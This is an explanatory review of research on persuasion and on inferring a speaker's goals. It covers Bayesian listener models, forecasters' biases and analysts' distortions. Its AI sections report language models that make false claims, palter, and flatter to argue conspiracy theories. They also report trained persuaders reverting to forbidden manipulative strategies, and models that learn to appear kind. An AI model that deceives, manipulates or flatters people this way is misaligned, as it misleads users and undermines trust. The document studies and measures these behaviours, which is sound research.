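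When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect while making few false claims. It did this by paltering, as Mary did with her news of Valentino's illness, stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even with the standard model, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy raised belief by 11.5 points, and checking each claim would not have revealed the purpose of those conversations.

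How accurate a model stays when told to mislead also depends on its developer. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for or against a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for it, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time, Grok 4 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 41%, and all three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 made false claims 4% of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. An observer who saw only GPT-5.2's statements would have had little chance of working out its instructions.

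An instruction is less reliable when training rewards behavior that conflicts with it. El and Zou's models had instructions to be truthful. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors a list of forbidden strategies, and first trained some of them on clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Before the persuasion training, the list and the examples together reduced the use of misaligned strategies by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger. Both models soon returned to the forbidden strategies during that training, even when their written reasoning referred to the rules.

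Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that a prosecutor used in a case, so that using one cost as much as moving the juror by 30 percentage points. With the list of strategies but no clean examples, this cut the use of misaligned strategies by a little over half, but the prosecutors gained only about a quarter in persuasiveness, far less than without the penalty. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples gave the best results:

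| Prosecutor | Fall in misaligned strategies | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, penalty and list | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, penalty and list | 55% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, with clean examples as well | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, with clean examples as well | 61% | 49% |

A model can become both more persuasive and more honest if the reward covers both. The penalty was less effective against distortion than against coercion. This may be partly because it applied only once per strategy, so a prosecutor who had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty. The same model also played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect distortions that the model failed to detect.

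### Persuasion outside the experiments

The studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues measured effects on real people and included some of the most capable models of the time. Wei and colleagues' results, and nearly all of El and Zou's, come from small models and simulated audiences. These results show what can happen when training rewards only success with an audience, but not how often commercial developers train this way or how much their other training counteracts it.

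Even the effects on real people may be smaller in ordinary life. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who agreed to a conversation with a stranger. In the 2026 study, these conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people choose to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for that long. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

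Changing people's opinions does not always change what they do. Costello and colleagues' participants believed a conspiracy theory more after a conversation in favour of it, but they were hardly more willing to post in support of it. Requests for money had a clearer effect. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

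There is some evidence that aiming to please also causes problems in systems in everyday use. OpenAI withdrew a change to ChatGPT's personality after complaints that the chatbot had become too agreeable. But such cases become known because users or journalists notice the behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants mostly failed to notice when a persuader's claims were false.

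## How can a listener infer a speaker's goal from what is said?

The experimenters who trained models to persuade knew each model's objective because they had chosen it. Most listeners have to infer the objective from the speaker's statements, and they usually want to learn about the world from the same statements. The two problems are hard to separate. When a waiter recommends the fish, knowing what the waiter wants would help a diner judge how good the fish is, and vice versa.

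### Two unknowns

The Rational Speech Act model gives the probability that a speaker with goal g will say u when the true state of the world is s. A listener can run the model backwards with Bayes' rule and weigh every combination of state and goal at once:

P(s, g | u) ∝ P(u | s, g) · P(s) · P(g).

P(s) and P(g) are the listener's beliefs about the state of the world and the speaker's goal before he speaks. She gets her new belief about each goal by adding up the results across all states, and her new belief about each state by adding them up across all goals.

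A listener can rarely work out both the speaker's goal and the truth from a single statement, but if she already knows one, she can infer a lot about the other. Scontras and colleagues describe this in an early version of the model of polite speech, which can infer the speaker's likely goals from the utterance and the true state, or the likely state from the utterance and the goals. If Ann says "It was amazing" about Bob's poem and he knows it is awful, he can infer that she is being kind. If he knows instead that she never flatters anyone, he can infer that the poem is good.

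### Ten good reviews

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example publishes a success on each of the first ten days. A persuader was certain to produce this record. If the listener knows that the device works 60% of the time, she can calculate that an informer, who picks each day's trial at random, had a probability of only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, of producing it. The likelihood ratio is

1 / 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 165,

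so the ten reports favour the persuader by 165 to 1.

Now suppose she knows nothing about the device and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally probable. The informer's probability of ten successes is then an average over all the possible rates:

∫₀¹ θ¹⁰ dθ = 1/11.

The same reports now favour the persuader by only 11 to 1, because they have an innocent explanation: the device may be very good. What she knows about the device makes a large difference:

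| What the listener knows | Likelihood ratio for the persuader |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the success rate | 11 : 1 |
| It worked in 6 of her own 10 trials | 44 : 1 |
| It works 60% of the time | 165 : 1 |
| It works 90% of the time | 2.9 : 1 |

A listener can expose a speaker's motive, or clear an honest reviewer as in the last row, by comparing what the speaker says with what she independently knows to be true. More reports are a poor substitute for that knowledge. After a hundred favourable reports and nothing to compare them with, she would still have a ratio of only 101 to 1, so she would do better to try the device a few times or ask some of its owners.

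She still has to multiply these ratios by the odds she started with. If she thought that one reviewer in a hundred was a persuader, ten favourable reports would raise the probability that this reviewer is one to 63% if she knew the true rate and to 10% if she did not.

Her uncertainty about the reviewer also limits what she learns about the device. A listener who was sure that he was an informer would now expect a success rate of 92%. If she began by thinking the two kinds of reviewer equally common, she now puts a probability of 11/12 on the persuader, whose reports carry no information about the rate. Her expected rate is therefore 53%, barely above the 50% she started with. It peaked at 56% after the second report. Each further report of success lowers it slightly, because it does more to convince her that the reviewer is biased than that the device is good.

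### One bad review

A persuader who only ever publishes successes would give himself away by his perfect record, and a single failure would clear him completely. But he may know this. Suppose the listener allows for a cleverer persuader who publishes a failure on one day in ten, chosen at random. Her likelihood ratios for this persuader over the informer are:

| Reports | If she knows the rate is 60% | If she knows nothing about the rate |
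|---|---|---|
| Ten favourable | 58 : 1 | 3.8 : 1 |
| Nine favourable, one unfavourable | 9.6 : 1 | 4.3 : 1 |

If she knows the rate, each favourable report multiplies the ratio by 1.5 (0.9/0.6) and each unfavourable one multiplies it by 0.25 (0.1/0.4). One concession cancels the suspicion raised by three or four favourable reports, but nine successes in ten still look odd for a device that works 60% of the time. If she doesn't know the rate, she learns almost nothing about him from the concession, because an honest reviewer of a good device might easily publish the same record.

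Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, looked at concessions from both sides. They asked 566 people to imagine being journalists with 5, 10 or 15 interviews about either climate change or a local election. All but one interviewee were 90% to 96% confident in a claim, such as that humans cause climate change, and the other was 4% confident. The participants could quote up to three people. Average confidence across all ten interviews, in the ten-interview version, was 84%. Three quotations would average about 93% without the dissenter and 63% with him, so a journalist who wanted to convey the average as closely as possible should have left him out. Most participants included him, as often with fifteen interviews as with five.

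Perfors and colleagues suspect that the participants wanted to look impartial. The instructions encouraged this by reminding them that they wanted to be a trusted news source, though some may simply have wanted to show the range of opinion. But in a second study with 571 people, readers of a unanimous article did most often call its author biased, while readers of an article with the dissenter most often called its author impartial.

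The dissenter also made the article less convincing. Readers' average confidence in the claim was 82.8% without him and 69.0% with him. A persuader who cares only about today's readers would therefore do better to leave him out, at least if those readers are no more suspicious than these were.

### Weak arguments that backfire

An argument can also fail because it is too weak. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The testimony points towards guilt, but a juror may think the defendant more likely to be innocent after hearing it, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. Car buyers make a similar inference from a dealer's silence, but here the speaker has offered some evidence for his side.

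Barnett and colleagues derive the effect from the persuasion weight β. Their speaker chooses among true pieces of evidence that are all equally informative, so the informing part of his utility is the same for each and drops out. He shows item u with probability

P(u) ∝ P(w* | u)^β,

where w* is the state he wants believed and P(w* | u) is the probability that a literal listener would give it after seeing u. (The formula sets α, the reliability of the speaker's choices, to 1, because only the product of α and β matters here.) Suppose one item would make a literal listener 80% confident and another 60%. The speaker shows the stronger item (80/60)^β times as often as the weaker. That makes them equally frequent if β is zero. If β is 10, he shows the stronger one about 18 times as often.

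A listener who believes that β is large, meaning that the speaker strongly favors his strongest evidence, will take a weak item as a sign that he had nothing stronger. If she believes that β is zero, she should take the item at face value, because he would have picked it at random. So weak evidence should backfire only when the listener expects the speaker to show the best he has.

To test this, they invented a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks that are hidden from a judge, each from one to nine inches long. One contestant is rewarded if the judge decides the average length is more than five inches, and the other if the judge decides it is less. The judge knows about these rewards, and each contestant may show the judge one stick.

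Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" goes first. If the lengths are whole numbers of inches and all equally probable, the judge should start with a 47% probability that the average is above five, because there is a 7% chance that it is exactly five. What she should think after seeing a stick depends on how he chose it:

| Stick he shows | Probability of "longer" if he chose at random | Probability of "longer" if he showed his longest |
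|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A six-inch stick chosen at random is slight evidence that the five sticks average more than five inches. But if it is the longest of the five, the other four would all have to be close to six inches for the average to exceed five. Even an eight-inch stick does not help a contestant if the judge expects him to show his longest.

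The experiment's 723 participants first took the contestants' perspective. They looked at sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show first. They then acted as judges, saw one stick from a new set, and marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant.

Two-thirds of them (485) had expected the contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing a weak stick, an inch from the midpoint, these participants moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7. The other 238 had expected something less extreme, and averaged 50.1 after seeing a weak stick. An earlier run with 708 people gave a similar result. One participant explained that the contestant "would have shown a longer one if it was there".

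An average of 34.7 is well above the 3% that an ideal judge would reach if she were certain of seeing the longest stick. This fits a moderate persuasion weight, β, for which Barnett and colleagues' best estimate was 2.26. In the example with items of 80% and 60%, a contestant with that weight would show the stronger item only about 1.9 times as often as the weaker one.

Some of the 238 participants may have considered that a speaker would try not to seem biased. One said that a contestant should "show some variation to gain trust", much like the journalists who quoted the dissenter. Barnett and colleagues can represent this by adding a penalty that grows with the bias the listener would infer from the speaker's choice. Allowing for participants who reasoned this way improved the model's fit slightly, but the researchers left a proper test to later work.

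### Explanations that leave out the speaker

Weak evidence can backfire for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. Normally, it should shift beliefs slightly in the direction it supports. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) gives the example of a candy drawn from one of two equally probable bags. If the candy is a caramel, the probability that it came from the bag with 55 caramels and 45 green candies should rise from 50% to 55%.

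The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that participants who received weak evidence for a prediction could consider it less likely than participants who received none (Brown University, 2011). They attribute this to people concentrating on the one weak cause they hear about and forgetting the others. One of their questions concerned the spread of hybrid and electric cars. Someone who reads about a minor measure to promote electric cars may judge only whether that measure would be enough, and not think about petrol prices. According to the abstract of their paper, quoted in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a second experiment ruled out the explanation that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence.

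Barnett and colleagues accept that both mechanisms may exist. They argue that the effect alone cannot distinguish between them, so researchers should look at when it occurs. Neglect of other causes seems a poor explanation for the Stick Contest, where the evidence was part of the average, not a cause of a future event.

A better rival there is the idea that people hold evidence to a minimum standard. The formula is

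new belief = old belief + η · (strength of evidence − R),

where η says how far people adjust their beliefs and R is the standard. If R is zero, any favourable evidence raises belief. If R is higher, evidence that is favourable but falls short of the standard lowers it. Nobody needs to think about the speaker.

Barnett and colleagues fitted these models to the judges' answers and scored them with a measure that penalizes flexibility. Lower scores are better:

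| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Adjustment with R = 0 | 57.7 |
| Adjustment with a minimum standard | −13.3 |
| Listener who reasons about the speaker, same for everyone | −13.3 |
| Listener who reasons about the speaker, depending on what each participant expected | −16.4 |

The minimum standard scored the same as the basic social model. The social model scored higher only when it included which stick each participant had expected, and its lead of about three points is small given that each score has a standard error of around nine. Barnett and colleagues did not test a minimum standard that varied with those expectations. Such a model might have done just as well, and they acknowledge that ideas about the speaker could set the standard.

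The difference between the two groups of participants is therefore stronger evidence for the social explanation than the scores. A theory that leaves out the speaker doesn't explain why people's predictions about contestants would be related to their judgements about sticks. But the researchers measured those predictions rather than assigning them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since 97% of one group and 96% of the other gave consistent answers to later questions. Every participant thought about the contestants' choices before judging, which may have led some to consider motives they would otherwise have ignored. Barnett and colleagues suggest training people to expect strong or weak evidence first, which would give a firmer test.

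### Vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Being vigilant in this sense means keeping track of a source's competence and motives when deciding how much to believe. A reliable informant must have genuine information and intend to share it, and both conditions can vary with the topic and the circumstances. In the paper's example, one might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

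Sperber and colleagues call vigilance the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust each other not to collide because everyone watches the others a little and pays more attention when somebody behaves strangely.

Some psychologists believe that people accept what they hear by default and examine it only afterwards. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants learned made-up statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so participants had no reason to make the effort. In a later experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good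 father", participants did not automatically accept what they were told.

*Epistemic Vigilance* reviews evidence that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training. What a speaker knows and stands to gain may be a better guide than his manner. By the age of four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. But the paper is a survey and a proposal, and it does not specify how people should combine what they know about a speaker's character and his incentives.

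*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* supplies a formula for this. The speaker chooses his advice according to a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ · (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) · (speaker's reward).

λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone who considers only himself to 1 for someone who considers only the listener. The listener then works backwards from the advice to what she would gain by following it.

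Suppose a woman hears a recommendation for a credit card that is equally likely to be better or worse than her own. A better card is worth 1 to her and a worse one −1, and a referral bonus is worth 1 to the speaker. If he says nothing, both get zero. With the choice rule from the Rational Speech Act model and α = 4, these invented values give the following probabilities that the card is better:

| Who recommends it | No bonus | Bonus |
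|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.3) | 77% | 54% |
| Close friend (λ = 0.8) | 96% | 92% |

The bonus gives the stranger a reason to recommend the card even if it is bad, so his recommendation loses most of its value as evidence. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The bonus hardly weakens the friend's recommendation, because the friend would not recommend a bad card to earn it.

The study tested the model on 626 people in the United States. Each considered recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the referral bonus was nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was. They discounted advice more as the bonus grew, and less if the adviser was close to them. Their average judgements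 in the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99.

However, a much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained individual answers about as well as the full model (32% of the variance for each). The full model did better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus depended on the adviser. To separate the two more clearly, the researchers ran a second experiment with 555 people in which the adviser's gain also benefited the listener, for example because the two would split the referral bonus equally. Larger bonuses then increased trust, as the full model predicts, whereas the simple rule implies that they should reduce it. Correlations with the full model were again about 0.96.

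In the second experiment, the researchers explained to participants that the interests were aligned, corrected anyone who got this wrong, and excluded 83 people who still did not understand. The results therefore show that people can allow for shared interests when these are clear to them, but not how often they notice them unprompted. People might also switch between two simple rules according to the situation, which would produce much the same behavior. In either case, a listener who knows that a speaker has an incentive still needs to know whether his gain would be her loss before discounting what he says.

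### Recovering the truth from a lie

Vigilant listeners can learn something even from a statement they know is false. When a friend who is always late texts that he will be there in five minutes, the person waiting for him may take this to mean thirty. Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, argue that such inferences are possible if the listener knows in which direction the speaker wants to mislead her and if larger lies are worse for him than small ones. If larger lies were no worse for him, he could text "five minutes" from anywhere, and she would learn nothing from it about when to expect him.

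They tested the idea on 131 students in a game with 100 red and blue marbles. A sender saw how many were red and reported a number to a judge, who tried to guess the true number. The sender wanted the judge to guess too high in some conditions and too low in others. To lie, the sender had to click on marbles to change their colour. In one version, each change took one click. In the other, each change took one click more than the last, so changing four marbles took 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 clicks. The students alternated between the two roles, playing against a computer.

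As senders, participants changed about 7.4 marbles on average when lying was cheap and 2.5 when it was expensive. As judges, they corrected for the sender's aim, guessing about 7 marbles below the report if he wanted a high guess and about 6 above it if he wanted a low one. They corrected by about 4 marbles more when lying was cheap. This difference must have come from their beliefs about how much someone would lie at that price, because the computer's lies averaged five marbles in both versions and the judges never learned the true number.

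They seem to have based those beliefs partly on their own behaviour. Students who told bigger lies as senders made bigger corrections as judges, and differences in their own lying accounted for 32% of the variation in their corrections within each condition. Judging others by oneself is a sensible starting point if one knows nothing else about the speaker, but it will lead an honest person to correct too little for a practised liar.

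The game made the judges' task easier than it usually is. They knew that the sender wanted to mislead them and in which direction. Without knowing the direction, they could not have known whether to guess above or below his number. The sender also had no reason to make his report look honest. Finally, the size of a lie could be measured in marbles, whereas it is hard to say how far "I never received your letter" is from the truth.

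## Can a speaker's goal be estimated from a record of statements?

The judges in the marble game saw a single number and already knew what the sender wanted. An observer who does not know a speaker's aim may still be able to estimate it from a long record of statements. The observer can compare those statements with later events, or with what the speaker told a different audience, could have said instead, or believed. Researchers have made these comparisons for economic forecasters, stock analysts and language models.

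### Forecasts and outcomes

A bakery manager forecasts each day's demand and bakes that many loaves. An unsold loaf costs her £1 and a missed sale costs her £3. Adding one more loaf to the forecast loses £1 if demand turns out lower than the forecast, and saves £3 otherwise. If F is the probability that demand falls below the forecast, she should go on adding loaves until

1 × F = 3 × (1 − F),

which happens at F = 0.75. Her forecasts will then be too high on three days out of four, and someone who saw only the leftover bread might think her a poor judge of demand.

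An observer who does not know her costs can work backwards. If outcomes fall below her forecasts a share F of the time, she is behaving as if

cost of forecasting too low / cost of forecasting too high = F / (1 − F).

A share of 75% gives a ratio of 3, and a share of 50% means that she treats the two errors alike.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), published in final form as *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). Economists had usually assumed that forecasters want to minimise their squared error. On that assumption, a forecaster whose errors do not average zero must be failing to use her information well. Elliott and colleagues instead assumed that she uses it well, and asked what losses from errors would make her forecasts the best she could give. In the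 simplest version, the loss is *piecewise linear*: α for each unit by which a forecast is too low, and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too high. The estimate of α is then the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast. If losses rise with the square of the error, the estimate is the share of the total absolute error that came from forecasts that were too high, so it also depends on the size of each error.

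They could partly test the assumption about how the bakery manager uses information. If she wants her forecasts to be too high on 75% of days, they should be too high on 75% of Mondays and on 75% of days after she has run out of bread. If they are too high on 90% of days after a busy day and 50% of days after a quiet one, no single cost ratio explains her forecasts, and she is probably misjudging demand.

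Elliott and colleagues applied the method to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries, and to forecasts for four of those countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the deficit was smaller than the IMF's current-year forecast in 15 or 17 of the 20 years from 1976 to 1995. If its losses from errors were piecewise linear, the IMF acted as if forecasting too small a deficit was three to six times as bad as forecasting too large a one. The OECD also tended to forecast too large a deficit for Germany and Italy. Canada's deficit was more often larger than the IMF had forecast.

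When Elliott and colleagues assumed that forecasters considered both kinds of error equally bad, their tests rejected in 36 cases the hypothesis that the forecasts used information well. When they used the best-fitting value of α instead, the tests rejected it in only 7. Much of what looked like incompetence could therefore have been a preference for one kind of error. But the estimates are rough. If a forecaster errs in the same direction in 15 years out of 20, they might consider the opposite error about equally bad, about 10 times as bad, or anything in between. Tests on so few years will also miss many real mistakes.

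A more basic difficulty is that α describes which errors a forecaster avoids but not why. The IMF might overstate deficits out of caution, to press governments to cut spending, or because it is sincerely too pessimistic. The test can catch a forecaster who misjudges Mondays, but if she misjudges every day in the same direction, the method will attribute her mistake to a preference for erring that way.

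*Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions* (Guler, Ng and Xiao, 2014) applies a similar method to two other forecasters. It estimates that the Federal Reserve treats overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as bad as underpredicting it. One reason might be that a false sign of recovery could lead the Fed to tighten monetary policy at the wrong time. This is compatible with Gemmi and Valchev's finding that the Fed responds to news without bias, because a forecaster can respond correctly to news and still make forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

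The other forecaster was a PC manufacturer that shared its forecasts within its supply chain. It behaved as if forecasting too low was about four times as costly as forecasting too high. It may have been afraid of running out of parts, or it may have wanted its suppliers to keep plenty of parts ready at their own expense, in which case the forecasts were an attempt at persuasion. Both motives would produce the same α. Even the costs are only partly recoverable, because many different cost functions lead to the same forecasts, as Schmidt and Katzfuss (2015) point out in *Interpretation and testing of point forecasts without directive*.

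### Wet bias

The bakery manager has to choose one number of loaves, and so may need to aim high or low. A weather forecaster who can state a probability doesn't need to do this. She can say that the chance of rain is 14% and let the farmer and the picnicker each decide what to do. If she says 20% instead, she is probably considering the consequences for herself.

Meteorologists call a tendency to forecast too much rain *wet bias*. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. Its near-term forecasts were well calibrated when they put the chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but overall they overpredicted rain, significantly so from April to September. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, gives the usual explanation that people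 notice when it rains after a dry forecast. Guler and colleagues similarly suggest that a ruined picnic causes more dissatisfaction than an unexpectedly fine day.

One can put a number on this explanation. Suppose the forecaster minimises the Brier penalty but counts errors on rainy days c times as heavily as errors on dry ones. If she believes the chance of rain is p and reports q, her expected penalty is

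c · p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = c · p / (1 − p).

She should multiply the honest odds of rain by c. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *TWC East North Central*, compared 116,125 Weather Channel forecasts for Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin with the weather that followed. Some of their figures are below, with the value of c that each would imply if the forecaster knew the true frequency:

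| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 73% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 76% | 2.8 |

Fear of complaints could explain the second and third rows, but a broadcaster that feared complaints about unexpected rain would hardly say 0% when it rains one time in ten. No single value of c fits the table, so something else must be involved. Some of the errors may reflect the difficulty of forecasting up to nine days ahead, as these forecasts did. In *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim attribute the pattern in the 2008 study to the Weather Channel's policies and tools, and mention that it artificially avoided saying 50%.

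The best evidence of a motive comes from comparing the Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, a public agency. According to Olson, the agency prides itself on calibration, and the Weather Channel has the agency's forecasts and data to start from. If so, the Weather Channel could have avoided at least some of the bias. But the two organisations differ in more than their incentives, as do the Federal Reserve and the commercial economists.

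### One speaker, two audiences

Stock analysts recommend buying shares much more often than selling them. They may want to please the companies they cover, which can give business to the analysts' banks. They may also be sincere, since an analyst who likes a company is more likely to choose to cover it. Comparing their recommendations with later share prices would show that the analysts were too optimistic, but not why.

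In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, revised 2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar separate genuine overoptimism from deliberate distortion by comparing analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts, which different investors act on. They compared small trades (up to $20,000) with large ones (over $50,000) on the New York Stock Exchange. Small investors tended to buy after any recommendation and after any new earnings forecast, even one lower than the last. Large investors discounted the recommendations and responded to whether the earnings forecast had gone up or down.

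An analyst who wants to attract small investors gains from inflating a recommendation and loses little, because large investors allow for the exaggeration. Inflating an earnings forecast would gain him little and damage his reputation with large investors. It would also displease the company's managers, who like to announce earnings that beat the forecasts. A strategic analyst should therefore combine a glowing recommendation with a modest forecast, whereas a sincere optimist should be optimistic in both.

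Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied data on American companies from 1994 to 2008, focusing on *affiliated* analysts, whose banks had recently helped the company sell shares. These analysts recommended "buy" or "strong buy" 63% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were, if anything, lower. They also kept a "strong buy" in place 40 days longer on average than other analysts and dropped a "strong sell" 24 days sooner, but updated their earnings forecasts at almost exactly the same speed. If they had been slow to notice bad news, they should have been slow to update their forecasts too.

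Affiliated analysts might still have differed from the others in ability or in the companies they covered. The main test therefore used only analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not with others, and matched each recommendation to a forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. When analysts were not affiliated with the company, more optimistic recommendations went with slightly more optimistic forecasts, though this could be chance. When they were affiliated, a recommendation one standard deviation more optimistic went with a forecast 59% more pessimistic than the affiliated average. The difference between the two cases was statistically significant in a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

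An analyst might recommend a company whose earnings he expects to disappoint because he sincerely expects rapid growth after a poor year. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested this explanation using analysts' long-term growth forecasts. Affiliated analysts were less optimistic than the others in these forecasts too, which makes the explanation less plausible.

They then tried to identify individual strategic analysts. For each pair of statements, they subtracted the optimism of the forecast from the optimism of the recommendation, after putting the two on comparable scales, and counted any positive result as strategic distortion. By this measure 56% of the pairs were distorted, which they describe as widespread. But an analyst whose two statements differed only by chance would get a positive result about half the time, and the median difference was only 0.02 on a scale where most values lay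 between −2 and 2. The measure is more convincing as a predictor:

| What the analyst did last time | Chance of distortion next time, same company | Chance of distortion next time, different company |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 62% | 55% |
| Did not distort | 49% | 51% |

The gap was much larger for the same company, so the measure seems to reflect an analyst's relationship with a company more than a general habit of dishonesty. The gap was about as large for unaffiliated analysts as for affiliated ones, which suggests that some have motives that their banks' business alone doesn't reveal. With older recommendations still in force also counted, the figures for the same company were 75% and 34%, but some of that increase is automatic because one unchanged recommendation can count several times.

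A speaker may also tell a second audience things that the public does not hear. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for cases in which an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to that analyst were selling it. The managers might have had their own reasons to sell, but those whose sales more often coincided with an analyst's public "buy" were also more likely to vote for that analyst in star-analyst competitions, as if returning a favour. Among the shares that the analysts recommended, those that these managers bought went on to do better than those they sold. Hirshleifer and colleagues had no record of the private advice, so they inferred it from trades and votes. Their evidence fits an analyst who informs one audience and misleads another, but a manager might also vote for an analyst whose published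 research helped her decide to sell.

The two-audience method works only if the observer knows what the speaker wants from each audience and has statements to both that depend on the same belief. It can also miss a consistent persuader, since an analyst who inflated his recommendations and his earnings forecasts by the same amount would appear sincerely optimistic. Analysts who know that someone is comparing the two have a reason to inflate both equally.

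### Working backwards from choices

When the statements are choices from a known list, an observer can estimate several goals at once. Ann's reply to Bob about his awful poem is an example. With the invented numbers used earlier, and with α, the reliability of her choices, set to 1, the polite-speech model gives these probabilities for her three possible replies:

| Ann's reply | If she wants to inform and be kind | If she also cares how she appears |
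|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 49% | 31% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 29% | 53% |
| "It was amazing" | 22% | 16% |

One "It wasn't terrible" favours the second set of goals by only 1.8 to 1. But suppose she judges ten awful poems and says "It was terrible" three times, "It wasn't terrible" six times and "It was amazing" once. Multiplying the ratios for all ten replies gives odds of about 7 to 1. A computer can work out how probable the whole record is under every possible set of weights, not just these two.

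Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with language models. They used Yoon and colleagues' scenarios, in which someone has to comment on a cake, a poem or a presentation that deserves between one and five stars, and had the models choose from the same eight replies as the human participants. Because a model might interpret the words differently from a person, they also asked each model which replies were true of work with each rating. They then estimated the weights on informing, being kind and presenting oneself, along with a number φ for the image the speaker wants to project. This number ranges from 0, for a speaker who wants to look purely kind, to 1, for one who wants to look purely informative.

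To test whether the estimates respond to a change of goal, they instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Telling a model to be informative raised its weight on informing and sharply raised φ. Telling it to make the listener feel good sharply lowered both. Yoon and colleagues' human participants had shifted in the same directions, but less, with a φ of 0.49 when the speaker's goal was to be informative and 0.37 when it was to be kind.

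However, the instruction to make the listener feel good mostly raised the weight on self-presentation, not kindness. According to the fitted model, the AI systems had started trying to look kind. This matches Murthy and colleagues' prediction that sycophancy would combine a strong wish to appear kind with little weight on informing the listener or actually being kind. All three companies' models showed this pattern, and it was much stronger in models that reasoned a little before answering.

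It is too early to call this a test for sycophancy. Murthy and colleagues chose the pattern themselves and found it in models they had told to please. They acknowledge that they did not check whether it also appears in models that developers have trained to be sycophantic. They also did not check whether it is absent in models that are merely tactful.

They also compared models that answered at once with models that first wrote out some reasoning. Without any instructions about goals, φ was higher by 0.23 for models with a small reasoning budget and by 0.21 for those with a medium one, so the reasoning models seemed to give more weight to looking informative. But the comparison didn't switch reasoning on and off in the same model. OpenAI's pair, for example, was GPT-4o and o4-mini, and any other difference in how the company built them could have caused the difference in φ.

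The training experiment was better controlled. Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on two sets of preferences with two training methods, in all eight combinations. One set, UltraFeedback, favours truthfulness and following instructions, while the other, from Anthropic, favours being helpful and harmless. As expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing and Anthropic's set to a higher weight on kindness. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. But the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of preferences. Qwen's weight on informing stayed higher than Llama's throughout, even when both were trained on the same preferences. An observer who inferred a developer's aims from the finished model's weights on these goals could therefore be detecting something the model had learned before this training began.

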